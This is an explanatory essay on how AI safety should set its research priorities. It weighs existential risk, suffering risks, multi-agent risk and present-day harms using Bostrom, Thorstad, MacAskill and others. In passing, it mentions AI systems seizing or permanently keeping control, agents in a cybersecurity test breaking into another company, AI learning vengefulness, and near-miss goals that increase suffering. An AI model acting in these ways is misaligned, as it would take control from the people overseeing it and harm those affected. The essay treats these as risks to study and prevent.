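# Extinction, Suffering, Multi-Agent and Present-Day Risks: What Should Set AI Safety's Research Priorities?

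## The question and its terms

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It includes philosophers who reason about future machines and engineers who test current chatbots for dangerous answers, and its researchers disagree about which harms should come first. Some think the field should work above all on the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Some worry more about futures with suffering on an enormous scale. Others point to failures that arise from interactions among many AI systems, even when each one does what its owner wants. Still others hold that every harm from AI belongs to the field, including the biased decisions and privacy breaches that deployed systems already cause, and that people should choose projects by how much harm each would prevent.

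The choice matters because researchers, money and political attention are limited. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that even how people define a field affects what its members read, whom they work with and which of them are heard in politics.

### Existential risk

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by their scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and by their intensity, meaning how badly each of them would fare. That gives a grid of six boxes, which he filled with examples:

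| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom calls an outcome "terminal" if it destroys its victims or cripples them beyond recovery, so the term covers a life sentence in prison as well as death. An existential risk is a risk of a terminal outcome for the whole species, one that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction meets the first condition. The second covers futures where people or their successors live on but have lost most of what they could have achieved.

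Bostrom names four forms. A *bang* is sudden extinction. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In a *crunch*, humanity survives but never develops into the "posthuman" civilisation he thinks possible. In a *shriek*, humanity becomes posthuman, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation changes slowly and irreversibly until the things people value have almost disappeared.

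Bostrom classifies risks mainly by whether their harm is permanent. He counts a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as an endurable risk, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. *Calamity Theory*'s *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on his work, objects that this sets the threshold needlessly high and demotes events that cause mass suffering without ending the species. The objection is partly unfair, since the permanent enslavement of humanity would meet the threshold. But the essay is right that a temporary horror of almost any size can fall outside the definition.

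Probability is a separate matter, and Bostrom treats it as subjective. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk given what they knew at the time.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the classification and described existential risks more loosely, as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. He also argued that reducing these risks should be a priority, because on many theories of value even a small reduction has enormous expected value.

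### Suffering risk

Bostrom's definition puts an empty universe and a universe full of torment in the same category. Althaus and Gloor object to this in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the worst long-run outcomes. They argue that many value systems do not rank extinction as the worst outcome, and that people often use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone, which ignores what survival would be like. They define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large relative to all expected future suffering, or at least to the part of it that present actions can affect.

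An s-risk in this sense need not spoil the future as a whole. Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so on most views the future would keep its potential and no existential catastrophe would have occurred. Yet the unhappy beings would outnumber the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived so far by a factor of a hundred trillion.

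Other authors treat s-risks as a kind of existential risk. Max Daniel does so in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, by extending Bostrom's grid in both directions. He widens scope from humanity to all sentient life in the universe, and extends severity beyond the loss of everything valuable to the presence of something worse than nothing, much as a lifetime of torture with no escape is worse than a fatal crash. This puts s-risks in the far corner of the grid, beyond extinction. Daniel admits an exception. If the universe were three quarters full of happiness and one quarter full of suffering, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard humanity's potential as fulfilled, and the s-risk would then not be an existential risk. The classification therefore depends on a moral view about whether happiness can make up for suffering, which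 clearer definitions will not settle.

Daniel's wording also differs from the 2016 version by setting a fixed threshold. It requires suffering that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. If the future contains a great deal of suffering anyway, an event could meet his definition and still be small compared with the rest. The relative definition is more useful for setting priorities because it compares an event with the other suffering that people might prevent.

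DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three sources of s-risks: side effects of large projects, deliberate harm by powerful beings, and natural processes that run without anyone's involvement. S-risks can therefore arise without anyone intending harm.

The difference between extinction and s-risk matters for what people work on. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would stop suffering from lasting longer than that. By contrast, a disaster shelter raises the odds that somebody survives but, to a first approximation, does not change the quality of the later future. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers such risks together partly because a measure that reduces one may increase another.

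### Multi-agent risk and the whole spectrum of harms

Unlike existential risks and s-risks, which are defined by their outcomes, multi-agent risks are defined by how they arise. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with some autonomy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers dangers that appear only when several agents interact, or that become much harder to address or different in kind when they do. It excludes dangers that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

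That rule excludes even alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which many researchers consider central to the field. Hammond and colleagues accept that alignment matters but argue that solving it would not be enough, because agents that faithfully serve people with opposed interests can still come into conflict. The failures they describe are miscoordination, conflict and collusion, of any severity. Their definition would cover two self-driving cars that block an ambulance because they learned different countries' traffic rules, and also two automated command systems that escalate a border clash into nuclear war.

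The spectrum-of-risks view does not use severity to decide what counts as AI safety. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's version, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems, and which they find in how many researchers and organisations describe their own work. The Safety Conception still excludes some research, such as work on whether a government may legitimately hand its decisions to a machine, or on AI that helps people flourish, because neither is about reducing harm.

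Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar position from a review of published papers. They argue that tying the field to existential risk may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They add that they do not mean to play down existential risk.

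The Safety Conception has no threshold, but it does not rank all harms equally. Under it, work on catastrophes takes priority if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, rather than automatically. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not prevent more. But someone who accepts Bostrom's claim about expected value could adopt their definition and keep the same list of research projects.

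### One event under four labels

In one hypothetical scenario, two rival alliances hand their trade, power grids and defences to large populations of AI agents. Each side's agents do what their own governments ask. In a dispute over mining rights in space, both populations commit themselves to threats, each expecting the other to back down, and neither does. The fighting destroys the institutions through which people could have taken back control, and the agents permanently run what is left of the economy. To run it, they create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer.

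Humanity survives but has lost its potential, so this is an existential catastrophe, of the type Bostrom calls a crunch. The suffering of the digital minds also makes it a realised s-risk. Hammond and colleagues would call it a multi-agent failure, since no single system malfunctioned. The spectrum view covers it because it is a harm from AI, and also covers the power cuts and job losses that came before it.

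Changing one detail of this case can remove a label. If people regain control after thirty years, the disaster becomes endurable in Bostrom's terms. If the digital minds feel nothing, there is no s-risk. If one AI system did all of it alone, the event is no longer a multi-agent failure. The spectrum label still applies after each of these changes, so it unites the field well but cannot rank anything by itself.

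So the four framings are compatible as descriptions but compete for priority. The people behind them also overlap. Kasirzadeh is an author of both *AI Safety for Everyone* and the multi-agent report, which also has an author from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Knowing which outcome is worst does not settle which risk should take priority. In a talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel rejects the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks, although it would favour his own cause. A risk that has no chance of happening, or that nobody can do anything about, deserves no work however terrible it would be.

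The usual test in effective altruism (a movement that looks for where effort does the most good) therefore has three parts. *Scale* is how much is at stake, which depends on how many beings are affected, how badly, and with what probability. *Tractability* is how much an extra unit of work would reduce the problem. *Neglectedness* is how little work the problem gets now, which matters because the tenth researcher on a topic will probably find easier gains than the thousandth. A very low score on one part can cancel a high score on another, and the case for s-risk work relies on this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay grants that a future in the hands of well-meaning people might offer more happiness to create than suffering to prevent, but argues that avoiding terrible futures may be easier than achieving a very good one, and that hardly anyone is working on it.

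Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the test. Moral argument bears only on the part of scale that concerns value. Philosophers can dispute whether endless tyranny is worse than extinction, but this does not establish how likely either is. Formal models and causal theories can show that a route to disaster is coherent, which is a first step towards estimating its probability, and they sometimes reveal a point where someone could block it. Experiments on AI systems show whether a failure occurs in the systems tested, and they give the most direct evidence about tractability when they also test a remedy. Incidents show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and what harm it caused. They are good evidence about present harms but not about the frequency of extinction, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

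Studies of people show what the public and researchers value and expect. They are most clearly useful politically, because a cause that most people find absurd will struggle to raise money. Daniel worried in 2017 that s-risks might sound "just too weird". Literature reviews show who works on what, which is evidence about neglectedness. The record of a research programme also provides such evidence, and if the programme has produced something that works, the record is evidence of tractability too.

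### The debate from 2002 to 2026

When Bostrom published his definition in 2002, he listed superintelligence among other risks, including self-replicating nanobots and nuclear war. Althaus and Gloor made their case for s-risks in 2016. As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they declined to rank the research directions they proposed. Clifton and Dafoe and colleagues published separate agendas on cooperation and conflict between AI systems that same year. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to treat extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of leading AI companies signed it. The statement did not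 mention suffering or harms already under way, and it firmly linked AI safety with extinction for much of the public. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh set out to weaken that link in 2025. In the same year, Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed their wider definition, and Hammond and colleagues catalogued the dangers of many agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in a report that August.

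## Moral arguments for each priority

### Bostrom's expected-value argument

Bostrom (2013) argues for putting existential risk first because so many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom regards this figure as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (one chance in a hundred million) would save a hundred million lives in expectation (multiplying each outcome by its probability), which few other projects could match.

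From this he concludes that people acting out of impartial concern should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok". Someone who follows it can ignore most of what makes one future better than another and compare projects by how much they raise that probability.

The philosopher Derek Parfit expressed the intuition behind the argument earlier, when he compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Anyone who agrees with him for that reason must count the creation of good lives as a benefit, or at least their absence as a loss. Maxipok also requires accepting that a tiny probability of saving an enormous future can outweigh a near-certain benefit to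 people alive now, and that the future, once saved, will be long.

### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's calculation counts the whole billion years that follow as the benefit of preventing one catastrophe, but another catastrophe might come a century later. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out how this affects the value of prevention, without disputing the ethics. He challenges the combination of two beliefs that are often held together: that existential risk this century is high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value. The first belief is fairly common. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at one in six by 2100, and the median guess for the probability of human extinction by 2100 at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19%.

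Thorstad starts with a model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% a century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

If someone cuts this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* without changing later risks, the probability of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. By surviving, humanity gains this century's value *v* plus the same uncertain future again, which together come to *v*/*r*. The expected benefit of the cut is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut adds more to the probability of survival, but the value of surviving is lower by the same factor. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth the same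 as halving it from 2% to 1%, and no action that reduces only this century's risk can be worth more than one century of human life. That is still a lot, but a cut of one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity survives for ten million centuries. Under the model, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires the risk to average less than about two in a million per century.

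Thorstad then tries to recover the astronomical value by changing the model. If each century is worth more than the last, preventing extinction becomes more valuable, but the gain is far larger for optimists about risk than for pessimists. If value grows as the square of the number of centuries, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. If every century instead has equal value, a 10% relative cut in the risk of every century is worth only five ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

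One assumption that does support prioritising extinction risk is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries of human life, for a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
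|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the danger has to be short and the safety afterwards close to complete. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of death each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should try to enjoy the time they have.

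Thorstad doubts that the danger will be short-lived. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because of new technology, and there will be more of it later. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but several countries each hold at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world under one actor would therefore multiply the number of people such a country cares for by at most twenty, well short of what the pessimist needs. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model attributes the risk to consumption, while pessimists attribute it to technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.

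This does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. Many people in AI safety have this route in mind, but Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many separate questions. Second, the time of perils doesn't have to be certain to matter. If it has a 10% chance of being true, in the version with two dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.01% afterwards, the expected value of the same action is about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century without it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead making a similar point, that it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability.

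Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting common errors puts the value of prevention well below the leading estimates. Astronomical estimates depend on a forecast that the distant future will be safe, and anyone who quotes them should explain why it would be.

### Better futures

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, accepts that the long-term future matters most but doubts that survival is the main thing to work on. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "Surviving" from "Flourishing". Surviving is the probability that we avoid a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing is how good the future is if we avoid such a future, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

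Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and a surviving future would be 10% as good as it could be. These figures are close to MacAskill's views. Eliminating the risk to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to only 12.5% would add as much expected value as eliminating the risk to survival.

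The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, and neither exists. If solving a thousandth of the survival problem takes as much work as solving one part in 36,000 of the other, the projects tie. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark" of priority. The 10% is also contestable. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) acknowledge that there is more to gain from survival if survival almost guarantees a near-best future. To many people, a peaceful, prosperous world without poverty would seem close to the best possible, not one missing 90% of the possible value.

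MacAskill and Assadi (2026) turn this into a direct argument against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*. In their example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable forever. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it would be with no risk; with the government, it is 95%. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, because the principle considers only the change in the probability of catastrophe.

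The rule would be safe to follow if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might move towards the best outcome over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. They also expect different groups to divide up the resources of space, so that some parts go well and others badly, and the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

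One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which should be judged against other rules people might have used rather than as true or false. The same reader suspected that most ways of locking in a bad future would destroy more than 90% of its value and so already count as existential catastrophes, as Bostrom's "shriek" does. Another reader noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This last reply is the strongest, but it supports only the claim that it may be easier to get help with survival, not that survival matters more.

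In practice, MacAskill would add projects on preventing a small group from seizing power, on giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as making it correctable, and on decisions about space and the rights of digital minds.

MacAskill and Assadi also show that a fairly common intuition has an awkward consequence. Many people feel that goodness has a ceiling, so that once a hundred billion people live wonderful lives, making the population ten times larger makes things far less than ten times better. Few feel the same about torment, where ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If both intuitions are right, then with roughly 10²² reachable star systems, even a minuscule chance of a universe optimised for misery is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a problem for the ceiling, but for someone who finds the ceiling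 obvious, it is a reason to worry about s-risks.

### DiGiovanni's case for s-risks

DiGiovanni argues for prioritising s-risks from three premises, each of which has its own critics. First, people should focus on the long-term future, because most beings who matter may live then and present actions can predictably help them. Second, reducing intense suffering should be among the top aims of that work. Third, the most effective way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes rather than improve typical ones.

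#### How much suffering counts

Moral views divide most sharply over the second premise. Some downside-focused views hold that it takes a great deal of happiness to make up for a given amount of suffering. Others give severe suffering lexical priority, which means that no amount of happiness can justify more of it. A third group holds only the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who holds the Asymmetry can still care as much about making living people happy as about relieving their pain.

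Classical utilitarianism weighs happiness and suffering equally and judges actions by the net total. A classical utilitarian will therefore usually put survival first if they expect the future to contain far more happiness than suffering, but not if they expect the reverse.

Critics of lexical views object that if nothing good can outweigh suffering and small pains add up, a vast paradise with occasional headaches is worse than a small hell. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) responds by comparing this with the repugnant conclusions of rival views. The comparison is fair, since a view on which happiness can always outweigh suffering implies that a hell is acceptable if enough people elsewhere are blissful. Some defenders also give priority only to suffering above a threshold of severity, which avoids the problem with headaches but requires them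 to say where the threshold lies.

The Asymmetry has a more technical problem, which the philosopher John Broome made well known. Compare three worlds: one without a certain child, one where the child has a good life, and one where the same child has a better life. If adding a happy life is exactly neutral, the first world is as good as each of the others. The second and third must then be equally good, but the third is plainly better. Defenders can say that worlds with and without the child are impossible to rank, rather than equal in value. That removes the contradiction, but it also makes many choices about the future impossible to rank.

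Another objection is that these intuitions may be a product of evolution. A fatal injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, and nothing it could gain in that time would improve those chances as much. Evolution may therefore have made pain more intense than pleasure and made people fear it more. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* addresses this objection. MacAskill and Assadi use the same evolutionary account to suggest that other beings might feel joy as intense as the worst human suffering. This possibility should weaken confidence in any exchange rate between happiness and suffering that is based on human experience. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that one person's joy, however intense, cannot compensate a different person for being tortured.

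#### Moral uncertainty and option value

Since these disputes are unlikely to end soon, DiGiovanni considers what to do while unsure which moral view is right. Nearly all moral views hold that extreme suffering is bad, but they differ on which good things matter. Work against s-risks might therefore be a sensible compromise, even for people who would not otherwise rank it first. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) also call this work a common interest of many value systems.

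Nearly all moral views also agree that killing everyone alive today would be terrible, but they disagree about how much of one evil to accept in order to prevent another. One way to decide is to average over moral views, weighting each by how plausible it seems, but this requires a common scale for values that come from different theories. MacAskill and Assadi note that philosophers have no agreed way to build one. On some scales, a view that gives suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of other goods can outweigh it, will dominate a person's decision even if they give that view only a 1% chance of being right.

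Moral uncertainty can also favour survival, because a surviving humanity can go on reflecting and perhaps find out what it should have cared about. This is the argument from option value. DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, human values usually no longer shape events, either because AI systems have taken control or because civilisations have spread too far apart to coordinate. Keeping options open would then require preventing those futures too. The reply is persuasive for disasters in which an AI system takes power, but weaker for a pandemic, where survival might leave people free to correct their mistakes. Proponents of option value also tend to overlook that a surviving civilisation could do harm that an extinct one could not.

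#### Can anyone predict the effect?

Someone who accepts all of this could still reject the first premise, because present actions have so many unpredictable effects over thousands of years that it may be impossible to tell whether a given project makes the far future better or worse. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. DiGiovanni proposes looking for persistent states, which are conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them. If people can predict which of two such states an action makes more likely, and which state is more prone to suffering, they do not need to trace every later effect. An alternative is to put future generations in a better position to act on what they learn, for example by promoting a norm against risking immense suffering.

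This helps extinction work more than it helps s-risk work. Extinction is the clearest persistent state, and it is usually obvious which direction counts as progress, while for s-risks even that can be unclear. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment research is robustly positive for s-risks, because it could give cruel people control of a powerful technology or produce near misses, which are AI systems whose goals are almost right in a way that makes the result worse.

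#### Why aim at the worst cases?

The third premise is that the difference in suffering between the worst futures and a typical one is much larger than the difference between a typical future and one with no suffering. DiGiovanni's main reason is that the universe today seems to contain little suffering compared with what a civilisation spread across many star systems could create. Familiar causes of suffering, such as disease and poverty, may also shrink as technology improves, even if no one makes a special effort to address them now. If they persist and the worst cases are unlikely enough, the premise fails and people should work on the suffering that already exists, for which there is far more direct evidence.

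This argument depends on how likely the worst cases are, and published views differ widely. Daniel, in his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both require the same technologies and neither requires anyone to be malicious. Sotala and Gloor call the two comparable in probability. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, though it adds that this is hard to know and that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on the problem. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since an s-risk in Daniel's sense need not leave the future worse than extinction. None of these sources derives its estimate from data.

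One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that vast numbers of lives not worth living would ever arise, except where someone created the suffering as a threat, since beings who preferred death could end their lives. Factory farming is a sufficient answer, because its victims have no such choice, and digital minds might not have it either. Daniel also insisted that concern about s-risks is not a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should obey God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. He argued that the probability of s-risks is small but not negligible. A non-negligible probability is the right standard, though he gave no number to show that s-risks meet it.

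### A worked comparison

An example with invented figures shows how these disagreements combine. A good future is worth +100, extinction is worth 0, and a suffering catastrophe is worth −100*w*, where *w* measures how bad the catastrophe is relative to how good the good future is. The probability of extinction is 10%, of a suffering catastrophe 0.5%, and of a good future 89.5%.

Project A moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival. That point is split between good futures and catastrophes in the existing ratio of 89.5 to 0.5, so 99.44% of it goes to good futures and 0.56% to catastrophes. A is therefore worth about 0.994 − 0.0056*w*. Project B moves a tenth of a percentage point from the catastrophe to the good future. This makes the good future more likely and the catastrophe less likely by the same amount, so B is worth 0.1 + 0.1*w*.

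When *w* = 1, meaning the catastrophe is as bad as the good future is good, A is worth about 0.99 and B 0.2. The projects tie when *w* is about 8.5. At *w* = 20, B is worth 2.1 and A 0.88. Above *w* = 179, A does harm, because the few catastrophes it allows outweigh the good futures it saves.

The tie at 8.5 comes from the numbers chosen for the example and isn't a finding about ethics. Project A removes a tenth of the extinction risk, while B removes a fifth of the catastrophe risk, so B is more ambitious in relative terms. Each row of the next table changes one thing, except the last, where the catastrophe is ten times less likely and B still removes a fifth of the risk, so the absolute reduction is also ten times smaller.

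| Assumption | B is better above *w* = | A does harm above *w* = |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 8.5 | 179 |
| B removes a tenth of the catastrophe risk | 17 | 179 |
| B moves only 0.01 percentage points | 63 | 179 |
| Rescued futures are twice as likely to end in catastrophe | 8 | 89 |
| Catastrophe has a probability of 0.05% | 94 | 1,799 |

The fourth row reflects the point in MacAskill's essay that a world that needed saving is probably less well organised than average, so its later future should be worse too. This halves the level at which A does harm but barely affects the choice between the projects, which depends far more on how much B can achieve. If B moves 0.01 points rather than 0.1, someone who weights the catastrophe at 50 switches from B to A without changing any moral belief.

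*w* also combines the moral weight of suffering relative to happiness with the size of the catastrophe relative to the good future. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view could therefore still have a low *w* for a disaster affecting a small fraction of a huge, happy population, and a classical utilitarian could have a high *w* if the disaster were vast and the good future modest.

Some moral views require a different scale from the one in the example. On the Asymmetry, a good future is worth no more than extinction if all of its value comes from creating happy lives. A then does harm at any positive *w*, and B is always better. But the scale also sets the value of extinction at zero, which leaves out the deaths of billions of people. Counting those deaths as bad raises the value of A on every view on which existing people matter, including most versions of the Asymmetry. Extinction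 also does not guarantee an end to suffering, since an AI system that had killed everyone might go on to create minds that suffer.

Multi-agent risk has no separate moral argument because the term describes how a harm arises rather than what the harm is. Work that stops AI systems from fighting each other could help prevent extinction, suffering, or both, depending on what the fighting would have led to.

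### The moral case for present harms

Suppose an automated system wrongly stops disability payments to 2,000 people. We can see that this is wrong without predicting the far future. The victims are identifiable, and some of them can explain what happened. An investigator can count how many were harmed and check whether a repair works. By contrast, a project to prevent extinction has no identifiable beneficiaries and no measurable success, and it may be unclear whether a project to reduce s-risks helps or does harm.

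Certainty alone is not enough to make the case. If one project is sure to help 2,000 people and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping ten million, the second helps 10,000 in expectation, and most people would not dismiss it just because it might fail. Certainty becomes a serious argument when the probabilities are both tiny and unverifiable. No experiment could distinguish a project that cuts existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point from one that raises it by the same amount. Multiplying such a guess by 10¹⁶ lives produces a large expected value that is no more reliable than the guess.

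Another argument for prioritizing present-day harms is that their victims are identifiable. Some philosophers hold that morality depends on what each person could reasonably complain of, rather than on total welfare. On this view, a woman who loses her income to a faulty program has a strong complaint against those who could have fixed it, while a person who will never exist has none. Longtermists reply that, unless humanity goes extinct, many of the people at risk will exist whatever happens, and will suffer no less because their names are unknown today. This reply seems right about future victims of suffering, but it gives less support to Bostrom's argument, in which most of the value lies in lives that will never begin if the catastrophe happens.

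Justice may be the best reason of the three to give present harms some priority. A company that deploys an unfair system has wronged particular people and owes them redress. Funding research on extinction does not provide it, just as a driver who injures a pedestrian cannot make up for it by donating to a malaria charity. Who is harmed matters as well as how much harm there is, particularly if the same groups are harmed repeatedly. Longtermists can accept all this. MacAskill says that his case for better futures does not require people to maximise good outcomes by any means, and he includes special obligations to people alive now among the considerations to weigh. But the obligation to repair harm falls mainly on those who build, sell and regulate the systems, so it does not show that an independent researcher who wronged nobody must work on present harms.

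Others direct the complaint at the movement itself. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) discusses the charge that longtermism enriches itself by indulging the techno-utopian fantasies of wealthy donors while ignoring where their wealth came from. She considers the charge correct but badly incomplete. The charge gives outsiders a good reason to examine who sets the priorities and who pays. But it doesn't affect how likely extinction is, and an argument for preventing extinction could be sound even if every donor who liked it had selfish reasons.

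The main longtermist reply appeals to the scale of the future and faces all the difficulties above, but another reply counts only people now alive. Extinction would kill all of them, about eight billion people, so cutting its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation. Someone who cares only about existing people could put extinction first on this basis, and MacAskill observes that obligations to the present generally favour work on survival. Bostrom's argument, however, depends heavily on people not yet born. If his cut of a millionth of a percentage point is applied only to present people, the expected saving falls from a hundred million lives to 80. A project that saved 80 lives would be worth doing, but it would have to compete with ordinary work on the systems that are hurting people now.

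## How suffering and conflict between AI systems could arise

Nobody can act on the moral case for preventing s-risks until someone can describe how such suffering would come about. Most of the proposed mechanisms are theoretical, and none can be used to estimate how likely that suffering is.

### Three routes to suffering on a vast scale

DiGiovanni calls s-risks incidental if they are side effects, agential if somebody intends them, and natural if nobody is involved.

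Factory farming is the obvious precedent for an incidental s-risk. By 2020, meat producers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer. In a future case, a civilisation about to settle other star systems might simulate evolution on many imaginary planets to predict what kinds of intelligent life it may meet. If the simulations are detailed enough, the animals in them may be able to feel, and each run would then contain countless generations that starve or are killed by predators. The engineers might leave this suffering in because removing it would take effort and make the forecasts less accurate.

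This scenario assumes that computer programs can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and that so much detail is worth the computing power it takes. DiGiovanni raises a similar doubt about digital workers. If minds that work without suffering turn out to be very easy to design, that risk mostly disappears on its own.

In one possible agential s-risk, a dictator uses AI to stay in power, makes digital copies of dissidents' minds, and keeps the copies in a simulated prison for thousands of years. He could do this without being a sadist, since many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them, and cruel punishments also let a ruler display his power. But sadists may be over-represented among people who seek power, because sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. AI systems could acquire similar traits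 if their training rewards them for harming rivals, or if they learn vengefulness from human writing.

A natural s-risk might involve wild animals on other planets. The Milky Way may contain billions of planets that can support life. If animals have evolved on many of them, they may suffer from hunger, disease and predators as wild animals do on Earth. Humanity's descendants might be able to help but choose not to, because they don't care, have other priorities or think it wrong to disturb nature. AI could affect who has the power to relieve this suffering and whether they want to, though it would not be the cause. People who can reach other planets can also create new suffering there, so DiGiovanni favours making future settlers more willing to help over making settlement more likely.

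### Near misses

Most goals an AI could have are unrelated to suffering. An AI whose only goal was to cover the Earth with solar panels might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create minds in pain. If people train an AI to reduce suffering, however, suffering already affects its decisions, and a small error could make it increase suffering instead. This kind of near miss could be worse than failing completely to give the AI the intended goal.

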